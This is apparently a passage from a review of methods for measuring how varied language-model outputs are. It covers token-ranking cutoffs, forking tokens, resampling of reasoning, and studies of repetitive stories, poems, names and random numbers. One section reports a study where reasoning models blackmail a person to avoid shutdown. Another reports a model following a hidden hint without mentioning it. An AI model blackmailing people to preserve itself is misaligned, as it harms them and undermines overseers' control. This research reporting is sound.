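Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the ranking on open-ended prompts requesting, for example, stories, jokes and poems. They stopped the model at a random point and ranked the candidates for the next token. They appended each candidate, completed the text by greedy decoding, and had a judge model score its grammar, meaning and overall quality out of 10. The cutoff for a valid completion was 9. They then repeated the process at the second and third steps. Even with only every tenth token from the top 1,000, three steps produce 100³, or a million, branches.

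These are some of the completions when Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with "In":

| Place in the ranking | Opening of the completed story | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045, the last library" | 10 |
| 208 | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 508 | "In", followed by a Chinese word | 5 |
| 10,002 | "In Eco-Station 42" | 10 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

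A cutoff at 100 would lose most of the valid openings, while a cutoff at 40,000 would admit many invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure this trade-off with precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. Recall therefore measures coverage of the valid set rather than of the probability. As they moved the cutoff down to the 80,000th token, precision dropped sharply near the start and recall rose slowly. The trade-off worsened from the first step to the second and again at the third, even with the best possible cutoff at each point.

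They tested 14 models. Among Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3 models of nine sizes, the larger ones did slightly better on average. But when precision was held at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. Each result in this comparison averages only three prompts and positions, so small differences between models mean little.

Precision also overstates the problem for an ordinary sampler, because it counts every kept token equally. A thousand bad tokens with a combined probability of 0.01 would greatly lower precision but affect only 1% of draws at that step. They become a practical problem when someone raises the temperature to get more variety.

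Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran a more direct test by restricting the first two steps to tokens that the judge had labeled valid, then letting the model continue normally. The average distance between the outputs' embeddings was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting among those that kept validity at 0.8 or above. The reported spread around each figure is 0.12 to 0.15, so the gain over top-k is suggestive at most.

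### How small losses compound

If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the valid outputs remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' compounding theorem shows when a loss like this is unavoidable.

Call a step hard if keeping the share of invalid tokens below 5% always costs at least 20% of the valid continuations. Someone who wants 90% of whole outputs to be valid can relax the cutoff at no more than two hard steps, because 0.95² is just above 0.9 and 0.95³ is below it. With ten hard steps, at least eight must lose 20%, which leaves at most 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the valid outputs. With fifty hard steps, at most about two in 100,000 remain. In general, if hard steps lose at least a fraction *r* of the continuations and at most *j* of the *m* hard steps can have a relaxed cutoff, then

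share of valid outputs still reachable ≤ (1 − r)^(m − j)

The theorem does not establish how many steps are hard in real text. The tree experiment measured three consecutive steps, so the claim that losses continue at this rate over a paragraph is an extrapolation. The losses are also counted in strings, and a cutoff that removes 89% of the valid strings may remove a much smaller share of the valid meanings.

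A second theorem shows that diversity shrinks even when the ranking is perfect. It assumes that each token in the ranking is a fixed fraction *q* as probable as the one above it. If exactly two tokens are valid, the invalid ones have a total probability of about q². To keep that below 1%, q must be at most 0.1, so the second valid token is at most a tenth as likely as the first. The effective number of valid options is then at most 1.36 instead of 2. Over ten such steps, diversity is at most (1.36/2)¹⁰, or about 2%, of what it would be if the valid tokens were equally likely. Raising the temperature would make the valid tokens' probabilities more even, but it would also raise q and therefore the probability of an invalid token.

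This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A model that gave two valid tokens a probability of 0.495 each and every other token almost none would be both valid and diverse at that step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted curves to real next-token distributions and found a sharp peak followed by a long tail, with large gaps between the top scores even on random-choice tasks. They treat the fixed fraction as a convenient approximation of this pattern.

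### Whether the labels can bear the weight

The tree experiment depends on the judge's valid-or-invalid labels, which agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the judge on only 73%. Random labeling errors would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly. If the top 1,000 tokens were all valid and the judge wrongly rejected one in five at random, measured precision would be about 0.8 at every cutoff.

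The pass mark also affects which stories count as valid. One story began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" and scored 8, so it counts as invalid, though many readers would accept it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked the effect of greedy decoding by sampling ten completions per token instead, and the curves barely changed, but this check doesn't remove the judge's errors.

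Tasks with known answers give firmer evidence, and the results are mixed. For the random-state prompt, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a cutoff rule that used the number of valid tokens at each step but not their identities. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reached full validity and full diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Ordinary cutoffs, set without that number, did worse because they missed the point where the valid tokens ended. When the task was to produce random digits whose sum stayed under a limit, the same rule fell short on all four model families tested. On one programming problem, correct and incorrect programs were also mixed throughout the ranking. Order calibration therefore fails in some tasks, but how badly it fails in creative writing is uncertain.

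The diversity measure also has the weakness of treating all valid outputs as equally good. If asked for any of the 722 acceptable pieces by Beethoven, a model with a diversity of 1 would name the Fifth Symphony once in 722 answers on average. This would suit a quiz-writer who wants obscure pieces, but not someone who wants to start listening to Beethoven.

A model that treats all acceptable strings equally can still favor one answer over another. If "yes" has thirty acceptable wordings and "no" has ten, a perfectly shape-calibrated model answers yes 75% of the time. Short fixed-format answers avoid this problem. For free text, the analyst would first have to group the outputs into answer classes and decide how much probability each class should have.

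### Resampling from the middle of an output

The other way to explore the tree is to start from one finished output and find where it could have gone differently. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They produced an answer by greedy decoding and recorded the most probable alternatives at every token. At each position, they substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 completions for each substitution. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracted the final answer from every completion.

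Combining the completions gives a distribution of final answers at each position:

P(answer a at position t) = Σ p(w | text before t) × P(a | text before t, then w)

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens *w*. Take a model that is working out who the British head of state is and has written "The current year is". Suppose it continues with "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with 0.4, and that 90% of completions after "2021" end in Queen Elizabeth, compared with 5% after "2024". The probability of Queen Elizabeth is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.56. Once the model has written "2021", it jumps to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues call a token that causes such a shift a forking token.

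The 2024 formula also weights each sampled completion by its probability. For completions drawn at random, this would count probable texts twice and let a few short ones dominate the result. Weighting all samples equally would avoid this.

To find abrupt shifts, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a change-point model, which splits a curve into segments and estimates how likely it is that a break occurred. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance that random sampling would reach the end of the output without picking a token that greatly changes the distribution of answers. With two possible answers, "greatly" means a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8 or more. They analyzed 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

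| Task | Outputs with at least one abrupt shift | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (mathematical word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze (stories with two permitted endings) | 7% | 0.27 |
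| CoinFlip (tracking whether a coin is heads up) | 0% | 0.20 |

With 30 questions per task, the percentages have standard errors of up to 9 points. CoinFlip has no abrupt shifts but a low survival rate. This is possible because the change-point model detects shifts along the text that greedy decoding produced, while the survival rate also counts tokens that would have led away from that text.

Some forks occurred where a reader would expect them. One HotpotQA question required the name of an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability shifted to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Confidence in that answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so someone who looked only at the final token's probability would have missed the earlier uncertainty. Other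 forks were much less obvious. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the most likely answer, wrong in both cases, was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by".

The method used about a million tokens per output, which cost about $2, and it maps only the alternatives that branch off from that output. At the first position, the distribution of final answers is close to the model's full distribution over answer classes, except that it leaves out openings with a probability below 5%. At every later position, the distribution depends on the text already written, so it doesn't cover outputs that diverged earlier.

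### How many of the forks are real

With only thirty completions, the curve is noisy, and the noise can look like forks. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 completions per candidate token on 100 multiple-choice questions, and with 1,000 on two of them. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size whose longer texts they resampled by sentence. The extra completions smoothed out most of the noise, but sharp changes remained at a few points.

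The noise shrank with the square root of the number of completions, as expected for independent draws. At 200 completions, two estimates of the same distribution differed by a total variation distance of about 0.045. The same scaling implies a difference of about 0.11 at 30 completions. Many small movements in curves based on 30 completions are therefore probably noise, but a collapse like the one at "Mia" is too large to be noise.

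The smoothness also makes it possible to estimate the distribution from fewer completions. *Forking Fast* locates the change points and pools completions from neighboring positions between them. With resampling at every fourth token, this made 30 completions about as accurate as 100 unsmoothed ones. Pooling helps least where the forks are largest, and on the 21 questions with the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Its 90% intervals contained the reference values only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used for development, so the estimates are usable but the intervals are not a reliable measure of their error. Checking only every 16th token misses forks almost entirely, so an analyst can't save computation that way.

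Later work has looked at which tokens cause forks. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches reasoning texts for competition mathematics problems at selected points. The most common branching tokens were variables, digits and operators, and on one set of problems 83% of the branches came during or just after a key step. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from a small Llama model in which a very common token led to an error, though the examples were chosen and don't establish how often this happens. In one, a comma after "There are 4 friends" began a solution that left out the birthday host, while the less common "invited" led to the right answer.

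### Resampling reasoning sentence by sentence

Reasoning models write much longer texts, so researchers usually resample them at sentence boundaries. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarts a model from the end of each intermediate thought and collects the new answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses many more continuations to look for the sentences that influence the final decision.

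Their main test was a fictional scenario in which some models blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. When they replaced a sentence, the same idea often reappeared later, so they kept resampling until it did not, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect on that rate.

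The comparison has a selection problem, because continuations that never return to an idea may also differ from the others in other ways. It is still much better evidence than a single reasoning text, where a statement about self-preservation looks like an explanation of the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also found a case without forks. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions on which the hint had worked. For each question, they took one reasoning text that never mentioned the hint, pasted longer and longer parts of it after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that reached the hinted wrong answer usually rose gradually over the text rather than jumping at one sentence. A search for abrupt shifts could miss this influence.

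Resampling can also spread its samples over many texts instead of concentrating them on one. To study how Qwen3-8B judged job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 reasoning texts for each combination of résumé and prompt version, sampled one new continuation from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. This gives a poor estimate for any single sentence but a better picture of the reasons that recur across the output distribution. For example, remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model toward rejection.

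### Mapping one text with DMAP

A "distribution map" can also mean something different. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an existing text into points between 0 and 1, each reflecting both the probability and the rank of a token.

We can construct such a point by lining up all candidate tokens from most to least probable and giving each a stretch as long as its probability. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, token A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.80, B from 0.80 to 0.95, and C the rest. If the text contains B, its point falls somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95.

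A token's rank adds information that its probability alone lacks. A token with probability 0.1 may be one of ten equally likely options, or it may rank second to a token with probability 0.9. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is on average, does not distinguish between these cases. In the construction above, the second-ranked token in the latter case always falls between 0.9 and 1.

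If the model sampled the text at temperature 1, the points should spread evenly over the interval. At temperature 0.5, the model would choose token A 96% of the time, so 96% of the points for that step would fall in the first 0.80 of the interval. A histogram of the points can therefore show which settings produced a text. Kempton and colleagues demonstrate three uses: checking generation settings, studying methods for detecting machine-written text, and searching for traces that synthetic training data leaves in a model.

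DMAP describes how typical the tokens in a single text are for the model that scores it. It doesn't show which other outputs the model would produce or how often. Two texts that give opposite answers can have the same histogram.

### Hidden probabilities, and wording mixed with meaning

Many hosted models return few or no token probabilities. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), the usual interfaces return at most the top 20 or so at each step. That may be enough for Forking Paths, which ignores tokens below 5%, but not for finding good story openings that start with a token ranked around 10,000th. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the distribution. In its example, "President" is followed by "Joe" with a probability of 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for all other tokens. Estimating how that 0.28 is divided may help to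 detect machine-written text, but it can't show which rare tokens lead to valid answers. Resampling from the middle also requires a service that will continue a partly written answer, and it can't start inside reasoning that the provider hides.

Even with full access, token probabilities reflect both wording and meaning. A model can spread probability over many first words even when every completion gives the same answer, and it can assign a probability near 1 to each word of a wrong step.

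*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* compares two ways of finding the points where a solution turns toward success or failure. One uses the improbability of the tokens. The other interrupts the model at each line break, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and measures how much the next-token distribution has changed since the previous line. To test both methods, the researchers estimated the chance of success at up to 128 points per solution by sampling 16 completions from each point. In one mathematics solution, ten points chosen by interruption captured more than three times as much of the change in that chance as ten chosen by token improbability. Six of the points chosen by improbability fell where the outcome was already settled.

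Across four models and two sets of questions, token improbability did about as well as choosing line breaks. Asking for the answer did better, but on the science questions the difference in average error was only around 1 to 2%. Noise in the reference values may hide part of the difference, because an estimate from 16 completions has a standard error of up to 0.125. The method also reads only the first token of a mathematical answer by default, so it can't distinguish 15 from 17 if the model writes them digit by digit.

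## Sampling open-ended prompts many times

Repeated sampling works even on hosted models that don't return token probabilities. When a prompt has many reasonable answers, the hard parts are summarizing the samples as a number and finding a fair baseline to compare it with.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to the public broadcaster KQED. They started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 queries with many reasonable answers and no single correct one, a dataset they call Infinity-Chat. For the main experiment, they chose 100 of these queries and sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and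 top-p 0.9.

They turned every response into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For each model and query, they averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty responses. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%.

Different models also gave similar responses. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a line of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about wealth and success, though this is less surprising because they come from one developer.

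Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so the cutoff is lower when no token clearly leads. With the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature raised to 2, the share above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, and 81% remained above 0.7. One version of the paper concludes that more general solutions are needed in training, while another treats sampling and training as complementary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), the main published criticism, replies that one sampler's failure can't show that every other sampler or prompt would fail too. It also argues that the human evaluations of min-p never showed that it increases variety.

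### Finding a fair comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that responses paired at random from the whole pool always scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they add that this only gives a sense of the scale and is not a matched baseline. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so one text might introduce a new religion while the other discusses oxygen levels. Two descriptions of phone cases would score far above 0.2 just because they share a subject, a length and a promotional tone, whoever writes them.

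Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a stricter baseline in the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them for 43 of the models. They used pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each response.

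| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 20% |

Much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore arises because the responses answer the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues still find an excess, because the 61% that Jiang and colleagues report under min-p is two to three times the share for pairs that express different ideas.

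This ratio is less reliable than it looks. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of response pairs, but it appears to come from a chart that sorts queries by their average similarity, and averages spread out less than individual pairs do. The excess would also appear in a pool of human answers, because some people would choose the same idea, and the full pool would therefore score higher than one with every same-idea pair removed. Testing whether models repeat themselves more than people do requires collecting answers from people.

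Embedding similarity can also differ from human ratings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes two Infinity-Chat responses explaining a linear graph whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.852. Three human raters gave the pair an average of 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, and the two definitions contradict each other. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and it was scored with a different embedding model.

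The measured similarity persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 50 responses to each of 12 requests for a metaphor. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original study, though they dispute what this number means.

### Rivers, weavers and the rest

The most famous result in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of 1,250 responses from 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the responses to two dimensions, and the plot shows a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". One version of the paper says that the responses form just two primary clusters, while another more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions.

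Two dimensions kept only 25 to 41% of the variation in the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Keeping 90% took at least 60 dimensions. Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each of 750 responses compared time to, using the text alone. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%.

These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 responses, mostly from five models, offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor in every response gives an effective number of 6.2 metaphors. Keeping only the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor lowers it to 1.86, and 85% of those responses used the river.

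The original responses from 43 models look even more lopsided: 90% include a river and about 3% include weaving. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, mostly because there is one very large cluster and some small ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, along with love, travel, food and others, so it is a poor guide to open-ended prompts in general.

### A million poems

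Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, worked at a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics to make 3,720 pairs, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every pair, and 16 open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered every prompt once, producing about 1.13 million poems, or roughly 70,000 per model.

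Each model was given each prompt only once, so the poems show what a model writes across thousands of differently worded requests, not the output distribution for any single prompt. Repetition across these poems is more striking than repetition under one prompt, because differences between the prompts also make the poems differ.

The models still repeated many words and phrases across their poems. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used "quiet" in 66%, and Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Some repetition was specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%.

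To summarize the whole vocabulary, Matthews and Hamilton drew concentration curves. They counted each content word at most once per poem, ranked the words from most to least common, and added up their shares of all occurrences, starting with the most common. They did the same for rhyming pairs.

| Share of occurrences held by the top 1% | 16 models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46–62% | 25% |
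| Rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

The human column comes from 1,442 poems on the Poetry Foundation's website, with a different mix of forms and topics. Matthews and Hamilton call it an approximate baseline and note that published poets are probably at the top end of human ability. The corpora also differ in size, and a larger corpus contains more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary includes more words. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the top 1% would account for 53% of occurrences in a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 60% in one of 50,000. This effect probably explains only part of the gap, but a fairer test would take 1,442 poems from each model and match them by form and topic.

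Every model also had a long tail of less common rhymes. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words in at least 9,817 different pairs, even counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. Larger models tended to use more different rhymes (a correlation with size of about 0.75), but rhyming words did not clearly make up a larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy, meaning that they can produce varied poems but seldom do.

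Some of the tail is junk, though. The words found in only one family's poems include "unwavsystem", which seems to be "unwav'ring" with a stray token in place of the apostrophe, and the malapropism "unrelentless". Much of Ministral's unique vocabulary is French. A count of rare words will include these unless someone reads the list and removes them.

### Why averages and concentration curves disagree

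Jiang and colleagues see models collapsing onto the same few ideas, while Matthews and Hamilton see a large repertoire that models seldom use. They disagree partly because they use different measures. Average similarity describes a typical pair of outputs, and rare outputs hardly affect it.

Suppose two responses with the same metaphor have a similarity of 0.85 and two with different metaphors have a similarity of 0.70. Model A uses a river 80% of the time and twenty other metaphors 1% of the time each. Model B uses a river 77% of the time and a weaver the other 23%.

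| | Chance that two responses share a metaphor | Average similarity | Different metaphors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 21 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.7 |

The average does not distinguish these models. A single request to either will probably produce a river metaphor, but someone who generates a thousand metaphors from each and keeps the unusual ones will find many from A and none from B.

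An average can also make repetitive output look varied. Matthews and Hamilton compared poems by the share of distinct content words that two poems have in common. The average was 10 to 14% for most forms and 16% for haiku, the most repetitive form. But a model could put "light" in every poem and barely raise this average, because two poems with 40 distinct content words each that share only "light" have an overlap of 1/79, or about 1%.

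Sample size also affects which rare outputs appear. With 50 draws, an idea needs a probability of about 6% to have a 95% chance of appearing. With 70,000 poems per model, words used once in 20,000 poems will normally appear. Words that rare are a real part of the model's distribution, but a person who asks for a handful of poems is unlikely to see them.

### Counting answers that a user would find different

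*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead of using similarity scores. Two outputs count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. People labeled 1,000 pairs of outputs by this rule, and a small model trained on those labels sorted the rest.

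The benchmark has 100 prompts written for it, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from WildChat. Zhang and colleagues drew ten outputs per prompt at temperature 1 from 20 models, most of them from 2024, and gave each set of ten a utility score out of 10. A repeated answer scores zero, and each successive answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, because some users will have stopped asking. If a model gives an answer rated 8 and then repeats it nine times, its utility is only 1.8.

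| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family usually gave less varied answers. Variety alone is a poor goal, though. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o because many of its answers were bad.

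Sorting errors may also distort the low scores. The sorting model agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly separated one in five matching pairs, a model that repeated a single answer ten times would score about 2. It presumably errs less often than that on near-identical texts, because some models scored below 2. But a difference between scores of 1.8 and 2.3 may be due as much to the sorting as to the models.

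When Zhang and colleagues left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro came close to the variety of a group of people. The models could therefore give answers that repeated sampling rarely produced, although answers collected this way are not independent draws.

Small newer models show the same pattern on simple requests. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, reports that Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades when asked for a shade of blue 100 times. The paper also prints six sample answers to a request for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, and all six are *To Kill a Mockingbird*. That prompt is close to a request for the mode, so the repetition is hardly a failure.

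### The names of fictional characters

Names are easier to count than ideas, because two characters either have the same name or they don't. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models and various prompting strategies. Each story had to include five objects, given as pictures or as a list of words.

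Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name *i* occurs cᵢ times among N characters,

collision probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

With ordinary prompts, it averaged 7.3%, the same as if a model chose evenly from about 14 names. A model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

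A name's popularity among parents doesn't fully explain how often it appears in the stories. Leo is the most common name in both the French stories and the French civil registry, but 16.6% of the characters have it, compared with only 0.7% of the babies. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories is among the five most common in the registry. A collection of human short stories would be a better comparison than birth records.

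Mozo Quesada and colleagues also gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. New favorites replaced them. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named anyone before, named 78 Zorvath. Total collisions still fell by more than three quarters, with those on familiar names falling from 7.0% to 0.2% and those on other names rising to 1.4%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare the shift to squeezing a balloon, which understates the ban's effect. The bigger drawback was that the names became less realistic. In English, the share found in the US registry fell from 52% to 20%, and in German the share found in a Berlin register fell from 43% to 9%.

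A running count of names worked better than a fixed list. The model wrote the story with blanks for names and proposed five sets of names, and software rejected any names already used too often. Collisions fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the registry. As with the rhymes, the model had alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom produced.

In all four models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, collisions rose slightly when the model reasoned before writing. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that reasoning made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B on Infinity-Chat prompts.

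### People given the same prompts

A few studies have asked people and models the same questions. The eight people in NoveltyBench named eight different cars when asked for the best one to buy in 2023, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o offered variations on Silver Mist and Luna, and the people's suggestions included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. Across the 100 prompts written for the benchmark, the people's answers were more varied than those of most of the models.

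The eight people who wrote the human answers also co-wrote the paper. Zhang and colleagues argue that answers from people at one institution probably understate human variety. These answers could also overstate it, because the eight knew the benchmark was about variety when they wrote them.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares the spread of answers to questions about emotions in three countries.

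| Question | Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone data | Average cosine similarity | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Emotions, USA | Effective number of answer categories | 2.79 | 4.94 |
| Emotions, Mexico | Effective number of answer categories | 3.30 | 5.26 |
| Emotions, Chile | Effective number of answer categories | 3.23 | 5.26 |

Models were less varied than people in every row, but part of the gap in the drone similarity scores may reflect answer length. The typical model answer had 31 words and covered four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and covered one. Longer answers that cover the same four themes are bound to resemble each other. The models' answers also covered more themes overall than the people's, which the similarity scores don't show. The emotions comparison is cleaner because it counts answer categories, so text length doesn't affect it.

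*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to standardized creativity tasks were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.

Human baselines are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts with paid online participants, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

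All of these comparisons are between many people and repeated samples from one or a few models. Eight people name eight cars partly because they are different people, and any one of them would probably name the same car every time. Whether a model should vary like a crowd or stay consistent like a person depends on how people use it. A model that gives the same advice to millions of people might narrow a society's choices, while one adviser with firm views has little effect on them.

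### What repetition alone can't settle

Repeated sampling shows how often outputs occur, but not why. Jiang and colleagues mention training data, alignment, memorization and contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't separate them. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a better way to separate these causes.

A high frequency also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who keep reading similar outputs will come to think alike, but they measured only the outputs, not their effect on readers. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model that favors this comparison may be copying human habit faithfully. Zhang and colleagues accept that a user asking for a car recommendation may want a consistent answer. They are more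 confident about their request to roll a twenty-sided die, because everyone agrees how often each number should come up.

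## Tests in which the right distribution is known

The right distribution is known for coin flips, dice rolls and random numbers, so researchers can measure how far a model's answers differ from it. The answers are short and need no grouping by meaning, so any error beyond sampling noise is an error in the model's distribution. Surveys give a rougher target. Researchers know how a large sample of people answered, but the results may have been in the model's training data.

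In an early test of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked Meta's LLaMA models for random numbers between 0 and 1, and for sentences from a toy grammar in which every sentence has a known probability. The models usually produced valid numbers and sentences, but at the wrong frequencies. Larger models did better, and more examples in the prompt usually helped. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, did worse than the original.

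### One favorite answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a much more detailed study. They made each of these requests 200 times to OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1:

| Random choice requested | Most common answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
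| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% |

Only 15 of the hundred numbers appeared, whereas 200 fair draws would include about 87 different numbers. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o avoided it but answered 37 in 52% of calls. Similarly, when names were banned, the story-writing models repeatedly used a few others instead.

Jang and colleagues also stated exact targets, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. The total variation distance from the target is

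½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.30

When the two probabilities were swapped, GPT-4o answered B all 200 times, so it was using the instruction, but only to find the more probable answer. In another test, the target was 1 half the time, 5 the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which avoided the excluded numbers but left out 5.

A model that always gives the target's most probable answer has a distance from the target of 1 minus that answer's probability. This failure therefore gives a distance of 0.30 on a 70/30 split and 0.80 on five equal options, so a low distance may only mean that the target was lopsided.

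### Why temperature doesn't help

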